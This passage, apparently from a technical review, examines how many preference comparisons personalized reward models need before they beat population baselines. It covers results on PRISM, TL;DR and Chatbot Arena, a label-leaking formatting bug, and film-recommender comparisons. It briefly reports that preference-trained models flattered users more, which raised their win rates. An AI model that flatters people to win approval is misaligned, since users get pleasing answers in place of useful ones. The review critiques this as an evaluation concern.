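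Peng and colleagues ran a closer test with 12 new people. Each wrote a description of the interfaces they liked, typically about 28 words long, and made eight chosen comparisons. A model then used the description to generate 16 screens for each request. One selector picked from these using the description again, and the other used the comparisons. Screens picked with the comparisons won 60% of their matches against the alternatives, compared with 51% for screens picked with the description. Some people who had asked for minimal designs chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. However, the comparison-based selector also used votes from the 20 earlier participants, and no condition used those votes alone, so the result can't show that eight comparisons are worth more than a description.

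*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) also found that a general summary of a person's tastes helped a model predict ratings less than the person's reviews of individual items did. A language model wrote those summaries, though, and people might describe themselves better or worse.

A stated preference can still add to past choices. Zhang and colleagues found that a persona inferred from a person's history improved predictions, and that the person's explicit criteria improved them further. The form of the statement matters too. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) uses comparisons because people find it hard to express their priorities as numbers. Reacting to a draft is much easier, and a comment names the feature that matters, which a choice doesn't do. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent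 Preferences?* (2025), the success rate was often close to 100% when simulated users could comment on a preliminary summary, for example by asking for a shorter one, and far lower when they only answered questions.

Simulated users can make this kind of conversation look better than it is. When Bose and colleagues trained a questioner on simulated users who elaborated on their replies, it began attributing statements to them that they had never made, and they responded as if they had.

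Demographics can help only to the extent that people of the same age or country want similar answers. To test this, Ryan and colleagues used an existing prompt in which a language model receives a person's demographic profile, predicts their choice and rates its certainty from 1 to 100. The lowest ratings are for profiles with little or no relevant evidence. If the model's certainty matched its accuracy, a system could use the population average when the rating was low. If demographics explained 5% of the differences between people, one or two comparisons would provide as much information when k is 24.

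### When an informative pair is a bad question

Two answers can be hard to choose between because they are nearly identical, or because they are very different but equally attractive, such as a thorough but dull explanation and a lively but thin one. Choices between nearly identical answers reveal little. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative comparisons are between very different answers that the person finds equally attractive, because the choice shows how the person weighs one quality against another.

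People may not answer questions about difficult trade-offs the way the model assumes. Peng and colleagues saw some participants take much longer over certain pairs and change their answers when a contested pair or a similar one came up again. They suggest that a person may attend to layout at one moment and color at the next. If so, the answer reflects what the person happened to notice as well as their lasting taste, and a selection rule that favors difficult trade-offs will collect many such answers. Recording hesitation or the strength of each preference could help a model give doubtful answers less weight.

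Errors do the most harm when a method treats each answer as certain. If a person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the chance that ten answers are all right is 35%. One mistake can lead UserAlign to discard the person's true weights for the rest of the session. It falls back on the best-fitting weights only when no weights agree with every answer. Its good results with people suggest that this risk is tolerable when the goal is one good answer from a small pool. The same approach would be riskier for a profile that a chatbot uses for months.

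PReF measures uncertainty only along the features it has, so if none of them captures humor, it won't deliberately select pairs that test for humor. Mixing in some random pairs helps, because some will differ in humor by chance, and developers can reuse those answers once they have better features. Random pairs also give developers a fairer test set, because accuracy on pairs chosen for their difficulty is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones. The direction of greatest uncertainty may also combine qualities that rarely occur together, and the generator may then fail to write a pair that differs as intended.

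## What happens with human raters

With human raters, personalization usually improves accuracy by about one point, and several methods do worse than a model that makes the same predictions for everyone. Personalization works well on simulated raters, where Barreto and colleagues' model finished 16 points above the population baseline after 90 comparisons.

### Results on PRISM and TL;DR

The most useful comparison comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested Meta Reward Modeling against five earlier personalized methods. They randomly assigned half the people to train the shared parts and treated the other half as new people. They split each person's data in half, for adaptation and testing, and repeated everything with 20 random divisions. On PRISM, a new person had about three conversations to adapt to. On TL;DR, each new person supplied 50 comparisons, and each of the 20 people in the training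 half supplied 100 or 150.

Most of the models build on the output of Skywork-Reward, a ready-made reward model with two versions. The table shows accuracy for new people.

| Model | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 per training rater | TL;DR, 150 per training rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, version 1 | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, version 2 | 60.1% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Population baseline | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
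| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Group preference optimization | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompt only | 63.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, version 1 | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, version 2 | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

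On PRISM, only the fine-tuned SynthesizeMe and Meta Reward Modeling beat the baseline. SynthesizeMe leads by 0.3 points, but Cai and colleagues tested it on only a quarter of each person's held-out comparisons because the method is slow. Meta Reward Modeling leads by 0.7 points when it uses version 1, or about one extra correct prediction in 140 choices. Training on other people's comparisons helped far more, raising accuracy from 59.5% to 64.2%.

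The gains on TL;DR are larger but still small. After 50 comparisons from each new person, Meta Reward Modeling with version 1 leads the baseline by 1.2 or 1.3 points and LoRe by 0.8 or 0.6. In the table from Cai and colleagues, group preference optimization leads the baseline by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and variational preference learning is slightly behind the baseline. Both methods take past choices as input, so these results give little support to the paper's claim that such methods achieve clear gains on TL;DR.

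Collecting more than 50 comparisons per person does not seem to help much. The people in the training half of TL;DR supplied two or three times as many comparisons as the new people, but neither LoRe nor Meta Reward Modeling predicted their choices better. When the training people supplied 150 comparisons each, Meta Reward Modeling predicted their choices correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the new people.

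### How much of the gain is personal

The best PRISM score, 65.2%, is one point above the baseline, but part of the gain comes from a stronger underlying model, version 2 of Skywork-Reward, which beats version 1 even before training on PRISM or TL;DR. Switching to version 2 adds 0.3 points to Meta Reward Modeling on PRISM and 0.3 to 0.6 on TL;DR. Cai and colleagues did not train a baseline on version 2, so the fair comparison is between the two models that use version 1. They mark only the version 2 results as significantly better than the best earlier method.

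Even the remaining 0.7 points may not all come from personalization. Meta Reward Modeling trains its shared parts differently from the baseline, so it might predict the average person's preferences slightly better before it adapts to anyone. Testing the starting weights on new people without adaptation would settle this, but the paper doesn't report this test.

The experiments with different numbers of features come close to isolating the personal part of the gain. If a model has only one feature, a person's weight stretches or shrinks every score but doesn't change which answer scores higher, unless the weight is negative. Such a model predicts practically the same choices for everyone. Cai and colleagues found that going from one feature to two helped slightly and that adding more helped almost not at all. The personal part of the gain is therefore small, but it could still be most of the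 gain, which totals only 0.7 points.

In another test, the researchers removed the trained starting weights and fitted each person's weights separately. Accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's score and a point below the baseline. With only three conversations, fitting weights from scratch does more harm than good, and the trained starting weights help mainly by avoiding that harm. The learning curves fit this explanation. All the methods improve with more comparisons, but Meta Reward Modeling's lead is greatest when there are very few.

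The TL;DR result also allows a rough estimate of k, the number of comparisons at which personal data and the population average are equally good. If the entire 1.3-point gain is personal, two features are enough, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then the formulas from the earlier section imply that t is about 0.5 and k about 35. Even a model with everyone's exact weights would beat the baseline by only about two points, because the labelers share most of their tastes. Such similarity is plausible because the researchers had trained them to agree.

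### The conflict over LoRe

Bose and colleagues reported a far larger gain in April 2025. With fewer than four comparisons from each new person, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, ten points more than their baseline. If that result is right, personalization improves predictions after only a few comparisons. But when Cai and colleagues ran LoRe themselves, it scored 63.1%, a point below their own baseline.

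| New people | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, ready-made model | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| PRISM, population baseline | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| PRISM, LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| TL;DR, ready-made model | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| TL;DR, population baseline | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| TL;DR, LoRe | 66.7% | 68.8% |

*(The TL;DR rows use 150 comparisons per training rater.)*

As described, the two protocols are nearly identical. Both teams filtered PRISM the same way, used half of the remaining participants as new people, and split each person's data in half. Both repeated the experiment 20 times and built on a reward model from the Skywork-Reward series.

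The ready-made model isn't trained on either dataset, so it should score the same in both studies. Instead, its scores differ by 2.2 points on PRISM and 5.3 on TL;DR, so the teams must have formed different pairs, used different versions of the model or formatted its input differently.

A weak baseline explains part of LoRe's original lead. In *PEBS* (2026), an independent study, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 21,474 pooled PRISM comparisons reached 64.0% on 278 held-out people. This almost exactly matches the baseline of Cai and colleagues and is three points above that of Bose and colleagues, who had only about 2,500 training comparisons. Bose and colleagues' TL;DR baseline also seems to have had too little data. When they raised the number of comparisons per training rater from 100 to 150, the baseline rose from 60.0% to 64.3%, and LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4.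 In the later study, the baseline scored 67.8% with 100 comparisons per rater, and LoRe led by less than a point.

So the TL;DR results can be reconciled, but on PRISM a better baseline would account for only three of the ten points. LoRe's own score also differs by eight points between the studies. Careless tuning by Cai and colleagues probably doesn't explain this, since their version of LoRe did better on TL;DR than the original. Easier test pairs would explain a higher score for LoRe, but they should have raised the baseline too.

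A third possibility is that the adaptation and test data overlapped. If pairs from one conversation ended up in both, a model that adapts to each person could benefit from the overlap, while the baseline could not. There is no direct evidence of this, and two other methods that adapt, PAL and variational preference learning, scored below the baseline on the same new people. Bose and colleagues also chose LoRe's number of features on a validation set that the paper does not describe. If that set included test comparisons, LoRe's result would be too high. Rerunning the original code on a published list of pairs would settle the question.

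There are good reasons to prefer the lower figure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even with everyone's exact weights known, a ten-point gain over a 61% baseline would require personal taste to contribute more than twice as much variance to the score gaps as shared taste. With weights estimated from four comparisons, it would have to contribute even more. By the estimate above, personal taste contributes only about a fifth as much variance as shared taste on TL;DR. PRISM participants surely differ more than trained labelers, but no other method in either study found differences of that size among new people.

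### Three choices on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena-Personalized has the clearest break-even point in human data. Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM with one to four of each person's past choices. P-GenRM writes a description of the person before it scores answers. The population baseline with the same underlying model was right 67.2% of the time.

| Past choices | P-GenRM | Difference from baseline |
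|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | −7.4 points |
| 2 | 64.6% | −2.6 points |
| 3 | 72.7% | +5.5 points |
| 4 | 72.5% | +5.3 points |

The break-even number here is three. The third choice adds eight points and the fourth adds nothing, which is odd because learning curves normally bend gradually. Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum for judging whether a person is consistent, but the third choice carries no more information than either of the first two. Chance may have exaggerated the jump, since the standard errors are about two points and the dataset has only 131 people. Each row also comes from a separately trained model, so the low scores with one or two choices may reflect training that went badly with so little input, rather than how much a finished model gains from each choice.

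Training the same model without any past choices would isolate their value. Zhang and colleagues' closest test had P-GenRM score answers using only the past choices of eight similar people. Its accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena-Personalized, compared with 72.7% when it used the person's own choices. On the strictly filtered version of PRISM, the figures were 57.7% and 65.3%. The model clearly uses information about the individual. But it was trained to rely on a person's own history and may do unusually badly with anyone else's, so the gain over the baseline is a better measure of how much personalization helps.

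That gain depends on the size of the language model.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion parameters | Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | PRISM, 8 billion | PRISM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population baseline | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Group preference optimization | 57.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 59.4% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
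| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM, three choices | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

On Chatbot Arena-Personalized, using a larger model raises the baseline's score by almost four points and P-GenRM's by less than one, so P-GenRM's lead falls from 5.5 points to 2.3. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the smaller lead could be due to chance. On PRISM, P-GenRM leads by 2.0 points with the small model and 2.8 with the large one. The three methods in the middle of the table trail the baseline by 4 to 13 points, but the comparison may be unfair to them because the baseline was trained on the unfiltered data.

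P-GenRM reaches 75.9% on Chatbot Arena-Personalized and 68.1% on PRISM when it uses 16 analyses of the person and eight based on similar people. Those gains come from extra computation rather than more comparisons, and the baseline did not use that extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much people's own statements help a model predict their choices. They gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of information about PRISM participants and tested it on 15% of the data. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no such information, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices, and 64.2% with the instructions participants had written for a chatbot. Combining the persona, the instructions and the participants' ratings of what mattered to them raised accuracy to 66.2%. These results suggest that a few sentences from the person help about as much as the past choices in the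 prompt.

### When people judge new answers

In some studies, people judge answers that a system wrote or selected for them. The results are win rates, which tend to look more impressive than gains in accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 30 comparisons without knowing that the first 15 were for learning their tastes and the last 15 for testing. In each test comparison, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalized revision of that answer. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. PReF had learned its features entirely from simulated raters, so the result shows that such features can transfer to people.

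The 67% result does not show that the 15 comparisons made the difference. The system personalized each answer by revising GPT-4o's answer many times with random combinations of attributes, such as humorous and concise, and choosing the version that best fitted the volunteer's weights. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and may have had similar tastes. If most of them like confident, engaging answers, one set of weights could have pleased nearly everyone. The study had no control in which volunteers judged answers made for somebody else, or for the average volunteer, so the benefit of knowing the person can't be separated from the benefit of a revision that most people would like.

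The human study in *FSPO* has a similar result. People first chose between pairs of answers, and the model used those choices as examples when it answered new questions. The participants preferred its answers to those of unpersonalized models 70% of the time, compared with 87% for simulated users. The 87% figure also covers other tasks, so the 17-point difference is only a rough measure of how much simulation overstates the method's performance. The 70% figure measures the value of a person's own choices only if the unpersonalized models were otherwise trained the same way.

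A much larger study has the missing control. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four models at once, without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' preferences pooled together
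- the same model after training on those preferences with a small personal component for each participant
- a model with a description of the participant in its prompt

The participants preferred both trained models to the ordinary one and to the one with a description. The personal component added only a marginal gain over pooled training, even though PRISM has an average of about 46 ratings per person. If the researchers had compared the personalized model only with the ordinary one, as most studies do, they would have credited personalization with the gains from pooled training.

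The study may understate the benefit, because tastes could have changed in two years and the original PRISM answers were limited to about 50 words, which left little room for differences in style. But these participants were all in the training data, so the result would probably be weaker for new people. The trained models also wrote longer answers, flattered people more and did more to build a relationship with them. People liked this in short conversations, so a high win rate doesn't prove that a model serves its user better.

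Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the four models in roughly the right order but was poor at predicting individual judgments. A developer could use such a simulation to choose between models, but not to find out how many comparisons a real person must make.

### A test built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests personalization without asking anyone to compare answers to their own questions. It uses 2,830 questions that people had posted online, each with a list of what the person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Five annotators scored the first kind of answer at about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second kind at about 1.5.

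The most accurate model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which picked the matching answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the person. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Differences in general quality may also have helped, since annotators rated the matching answers 4.9 to 5.0 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.7.

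Adding up to ten of the person's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. Accuracy returned to its original level, and often exceeded it, when a separate trained model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. This agrees with the results on written summaries in the adaptation section, where models also benefited more from a conclusion about the person than from the raw record. But each person contributes only one question to the benchmark, and the history contains no choices between answers, so the results can't be used to estimate a learning curve or a break-even number.

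Results from Ma and colleagues raise doubt about whether higher accuracy on the other human benchmarks leads to better answers. They ranked six reward models by how well each selected the best of 16 answers, as judged by a language model that knew the personal criteria. The rank correlation between this ranking and benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for their own benchmark and 0.09 for each of the filtered versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the judge used the same criteria as their benchmark. Still, a one-point gain in accuracy on PRISM may not lead to answers that people like noticeably better.

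### The break-even number in human data

The human results support different break-even numbers for different kinds of model, and the differences follow the theory closely.

A model that learns from one person alone needs the most comparisons. *EXACT* (2026) trained separate reward models for ten PRISM participants, using about 20 comparisons per person. The models scored between 50% and 59%, depending on the underlying language model. Population baselines on PRISM reach about 64%, so 20 comparisons are not enough for a model trained on one person. Ten people are a small sample, but the shortfall is large and agrees with the estimate of k from TL;DR.

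A model with shared features and separately fitted weights, such as LoRe, needs fewer comparisons. LoRe was still a point below the baseline after three conversations on PRISM and slightly above it after 50 comparisons on TL;DR. The tasks differ, so these results only suggest that LoRe needs between four and 50 comparisons to match the baseline.

Models trained to adapt can do at least as well as a non-personalized model after three or four comparisons. Meta Reward Modeling did so on PRISM with three conversations per person, and P-GenRM did so on Chatbot Arena-Personalized with three choices. The gain at that point is less than one percentage point, except on the filtered datasets. The gain was similar in Peng and colleagues' study of app screens, where eight chosen comparisons added one point to a baseline of 61.1%.

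For a chatbot that starts from a good model of average preferences, the best current estimate is thus three or four comparisons, if the improvement doesn't have to be visible at that point. Human data are scarcest between five and 50 comparisons, where developers would most like to know how quickly the gain grows. PRISM-X could help fill this gap because it adds an average of 16 conversations and 128 judgments per returning participant, although many of those judgments are different ratings of the same conversations.

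## Differences between people, and what small test sets hide

The estimate of three or four comparisons is an average over many people. A personalized model can improve on the baseline after one comparison for someone with unusual tastes, but no number of comparisons will make it better for someone whose tastes match the population average, because the baseline already predicts that person's choices as well as any model could.

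### Near the average and far from it

The best combination of personal data and population average gives the personal estimate a share of n/(n + k). This share minimizes the error averaged over everyone, but it isn't the best share for each person. For one weight, such as the value a person places on short answers, the expected squared error is

t² × (c²k² + nk)/(n + k)²

where c is the person's distance from the average in standard deviations. The c²k² part comes from the pull toward the average and the nk part from noise in the person's choices. The table uses k = 24 and t = 1.

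| Comparisons | Personal share | Error, person at the average | Error, person two standard deviations away | Same distant person, own choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 4.00 | No estimate |
| 6 | 20% | 0.16 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 24 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 96 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

For a person whose preferences match the average, personalization only adds noise. This reduces accuracy only slightly, with the largest loss at 24 comparisons and smaller losses as more are added.

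The distant person gains much more, but slowly. After 24 comparisons, the model's estimate for them is on average one standard deviation from the population average, which is half the true distance. From the 13th comparison on, a model that used only their own comparisons would do better for them. The right k for this person is 6, but that isn't known in advance.

People with at least one unusual weight are common. If each person has six weights that are independent and normally distributed, 5% of people are at least two standard deviations from average on any given weight, but 24% are that far from average on at least one.

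Unusual people may also need features that the model never learned. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* argues that the training population must include people whose weights reveal every feature that matters for individual recommendations. Film recommenders have similar trouble with viewers who resemble few others.

### Raters who disagree with the majority

One of the eight simulated raters in the PersonalLLM experiment by Dong and colleagues matches the majority's choice only 33% of the time. The population baseline fails to predict this rater's choices, while a model trained only on the rater's own comparisons predicts them well. A third model shares most of its parameters across raters and learns an embedding (a list of numbers) to describe each one. It has the highest average accuracy in the study but only partly succeeds in predicting this rater's choices. Part of its training loss rewards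 it for predicting each choice as if a generic rater had made it, which may bias its predictions toward the majority's choices.

The separate model learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than a chatbot user would supply. But noticing that someone usually disagrees with the majority takes very few comparisons. This rater would have a 93% chance of agreeing with the majority on five or fewer of ten comparisons, compared with 3% for a rater who agrees with the majority 80% of the time. Predicting the opposite of the majority's choice would then be right 67% of the time.

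Few real people seem to have broadly reversed tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* fitted a model with one shared feature and a positive or negative weight for each person. It used 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries, and repeated the fit five times. Only 13 of the 1,000 resulting weights were negative.

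The average gain from personalization also depends on the mix of typical and unusual people. Barreto and colleagues varied p, the probability that a simulated rater likes each of 13 traits. At p = 0.7, raters differ from the majority on an average of 3.9 traits, and only 1% share all the majority's tastes. At p = 0.94, the average falls to 0.8 traits, and 43% share all of them. As raters became more alike, the baseline improved and the gain shrank. A small average gain in such a population can still include large gains for the few people who differ.

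In another test, Barreto and colleagues kept new raters at p = 0.65 but drew the training raters from populations with other values of p. The mismatch hurt the baseline much more than the personalized model. A company faces a similar mismatch if it trains its model on hired labelers' preferences and then serves the public.

### The worst-served tenth

Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the tenth of people whose choices each model predicts worst. For new people on PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling scores 37.9% in this group. Chance alone could produce this figure, so although it is worse than guessing, it doesn't show that the model learned the opposite of these people's tastes.

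If a model's true accuracy for a person is a, its measured accuracy on m independent comparisons has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/m). The table assumes that a is 65% for everyone, so any differences in measured accuracy between people come from chance.

| Held-out comparisons per person | Standard error for one person | Accuracy for the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 points | 21% |
| 10 | 15 points | 37% |
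| 15 | 12 points | 43% |
| 100 | 5 points | 57% |

Bose and colleagues count about four examples per person in the adaptation half of PRISM. If the test half had only four comparisons per person, the worst tenth would score 21% or less. The reported score is much higher, so people probably had more than four test comparisons each, which is plausible because one turn of a conversation can yield several pairs.

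If everyone were equally predictable and had ten test comparisons, luck alone would produce scores of 37% for the worst tenth of people, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. Cai and colleagues report 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%. This close match doesn't prove that everyone is equally predictable. With 15 independent comparisons each, a score of 37.9% for the worst tenth would indicate real differences between people. But comparisons drawn from the same ratings overlap, so 15 of them may carry only as much information as ten independent ones.

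The size of the test set can also distort comparisons between methods. Cai and colleagues find that the fine-tuned SynthesizeMe does worst on the hardest people, and they attribute this to instability. However, they tested it on only a quarter of each person's held-out comparisons. With three comparisons per person, luck alone would put the worst tenth of people at 19% accuracy, so on PRISM the smaller test could explain the poor result.

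A fairer method would use half of each person's held-out comparisons to find the tenth of people the model predicts worst, and the other half to measure its accuracy for them. If everyone were equally predictable, accuracy for that group would return to about 65% on the second half.

### Giving hard people more weight

The table shows how Meta Reward Modeling's extra weight on poorly predicted people during training affects accuracy for new people on PRISM.

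| Group | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Worst half | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| Worst fifth | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| Worst tenth | 37.2% | 37.9% |

Reweighting raises the worst tenth of people by 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 points on average for everyone. If all people were equally predictable, a general improvement of 0.4 points would by itself raise the worst tenth by about half a point. There is therefore little sign that reweighting particularly helps people whose preferences are hard to predict.

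This may be partly because the reweighting is mild. The model trains on two people at a time, so a "hard" person is only the harder of the two. If the threshold is midway between their losses, people with losses of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Comparing eight people at a time improved accuracy for the worst tenth but lowered it overall. Setting the threshold to favor the hardest tenth, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy without helping the hardest people.

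A high loss also doesn't show why a person is hard to predict. They may have unusual tastes, which the model could learn, they may choose inconsistently, or a few of their comparisons may be misleading by chance. Giving them extra weight helps only in the first case. In the others, it makes the model learn more from noise.

### How precise the averages are

Averaging over many people removes much of the noise. With 640 people, average accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 points if each person has four held-out comparisons, and 0.6 points if each has ten. Meta Reward Modeling's lead over the population baseline on PRISM is 0.7 points when both build on the same reward model. For comparison, Ma and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about plus or minus three points for models tested on roughly 1,000 comparisons.

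These figures overstate the error in one model's lead over another, because both models are tested on the same comparisons and only those on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 10% of comparisons, the lead has a standard error of 0.6 points with four comparisons per person and 0.4 with ten. Cai and colleagues also averaged over 20 random divisions of the participants, which reduces the error further. But every division draws on the same 1,287 people, so averaging doesn't show how the result would change with different participants.

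Even a precise average can hide how much individuals gain. If one person in 20 gained ten points and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise by only half a point.

### What a sound test needs

Mistakes in preparing the data can cause much larger errors than small samples do. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* found a bug in the code released with LoRe that helps resolve the conflict over LoRe's PRISM results. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, and a model could pick the right answer from the formatting. With the bug fixed, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than a ready-made reward model. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected their published figures.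 The bug doesn't explain everything, since the baseline should have benefited from the same clue, but LoRe's ten-point lead is no longer credible evidence that personalization works.

The same study includes three safeguards that other experiments could copy:

- **Separate conversation turns.** All pairs from one turn go into the same part of the data, so the model can't meet a test answer during training.
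- **Another person's weights.** The researchers predicted each person's choices with weights fitted to someone else. On simulated raters, a person's own weights did better by 40 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.
- **A planted taste.** The researchers gave two groups of PRISM participants strong, opposite artificial preferences. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong taste in that much data. It could still miss a weak one.

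The study also fills part of the gap in human data between five and 50 comparisons. It learned shared features and average weights from 140 people in Community Alignment, then fitted a personal adjustment for each of 60 new people.

| Adaptation comparisons | Average weights | With personal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

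This method never performs as well as the same model without personal adjustments. In a separate test on people in the training data, personal adjustments brought no gain even for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons. These results are averages for one method, so they don't rule out gains for a few unusual people or with better features.

### Measuring one person's learning curve

Measuring one person's learning curve takes many more held-out comparisons from that person than measuring an average across people does. Suppose a personalized model and the baseline disagree on 20% of comparisons, and the personalized model is five percentage points more accurate for one person. For that gain to be twice its standard error, the person must make about 320 held-out comparisons. At half a minute each, that takes 2 hours and 40 minutes.

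Testing only the pairs on which the models disagree would cut the number to about 64. The experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 50 adaptation comparisons from each person and fit models to the first 5, 10, 20 and 50.
2. Draw a large random sample of new prompts and answer pairs, and have every model and the baseline predict each choice.
3. Ask the person only about pairs on which at least one personalized model departs from the baseline, with enough pairs to test each model.
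4. Multiply each model's net advantage on its disagreements by how often it disagrees with the baseline in the full sample.

Step 4 converts the result into a gain on ordinary pairs. If the two models disagree on 20% of ordinary pairs and the personalized model is right on 62.5% of those, its accuracy is 25 points higher than the other model's on those pairs and five points higher overall. Also testing a model fitted to another person's comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from fitting the model to this particular person.

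Measuring how much people differ takes less data per person. Suppose each person makes 100 held-out comparisons and measured accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. Variances add, so the true standard deviation is √(6² − 4.8²), or about 3.6 points. The experimenter could also group people by their distance from the average and draw a curve for each group, as long as grouping and testing use different comparisons.

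Researchers could already draw a separate accuracy curve for each of the 40 labelers in Reddit TL;DR. The version used by Cai and colleagues has about 1,875 held-out comparisons per labeler, so a model's measured accuracy on one labeler has a standard error of about one percentage point. But the labelers had learned to apply a common standard, so their curves would probably differ less than those of chatbot users.

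## What film ratings and market research show about answers per person

Film recommenders and market researchers have been estimating individual tastes for decades, with far more data than chatbot developers have. The Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, supplied 100 million film ratings, about 200 per person. The best common method predicts a person's ratings better than a model of the average person does after about four ratings, close to the three or four comparisons estimated for chatbots. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because ratings also reflect how generous a person is with stars. Market research is closer to the chatbot problem because it infers tastes from choices.

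### How a recommender describes a person

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's ratings from many people's ratings, without needing any information about the films. According to a survey chapter by Koren and Bell, matrix factorization became a first choice for this task. It predicts person u's rating of film i as

rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is the person's leniency (how far above or below average they tend to rate films), and b_i is how far above or below average people tend to rate this film. The list q_i describes the film in a few numbers, and p_u lists how much this person values each one. Training finds all these numbers together.

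The last term is the weighted sum from the section on shared features, with q_i as the features and p_u as the personal weights. For a new user, the system keeps the film numbers fixed and fits only b_u and p_u, with a penalty on large values. This is easier than fitting weights to comparisons because the errors are measured in stars and the best p_u has an exact formula.

Suppose a film's list is (1, 0), the penalty is 1, and a person rates the film one star higher than the averages predict. The first number in p_u becomes 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the system raises its prediction for a similar film by half a star. After four such ratings, the number is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Personal weights move away from the population average in the same way.

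A recommender looks up a film's features, q_i, in a table that it learned from other people's ratings of the same film. Netflix had more than 5,600 ratings per film on average. A newly written chatbot answer has no entry in such a table, so a neural network has to compute its features from the text.

### Break-even numbers on MovieLens

MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the research group GroupLens, for years required new users to rate 15 films before it gave them personal recommendations. In *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users*, Kluver and Konstan (2014) tested how common recommendation methods perform with few ratings. They used a million past ratings by people who had each rated at least 20 films. For each test user, they gave each method between 1 and 19 of the user's ratings and had it predict other ratings by that user.

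They tested three methods. Funk SVD is a form of matrix factorization. UserUser predicts from the ratings of people whose ratings resemble the new user's. ItemItem predicts from the new user's own ratings of similar films.

The table shows how many ratings each method needed to beat two baselines. The film average predicts the same rating for everyone, and the adjusted average also accounts for how leniently each person rates. The figures come from Kluver and Konstan's talk and from GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, a blog post about the same study.

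| Method | To beat the film average | To beat the adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| Funk SVD | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| UserUser | Not given | 9 |
| ItemItem | 13 | More than 19 |

ItemItem was widely used commercially at the time, but after 19 ratings it still predicted less accurately than a formula that contains no information about taste, probably because a new user has rarely rated a film similar to the one whose rating it has to predict.

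Funk SVD did best partly because it personalized its recommendations the least of the three methods and favored popular films. UserUser instead recommended films that so few people had seen that the researchers couldn't tell whether users would have liked them. With only a few ratings, as with only a few comparisons, a method that stays close to the average has an advantage. The test stopped at 19 ratings, so it shows where the curves cross the baselines but not where Funk SVD stops improving.

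### How much of the early gain is leniency

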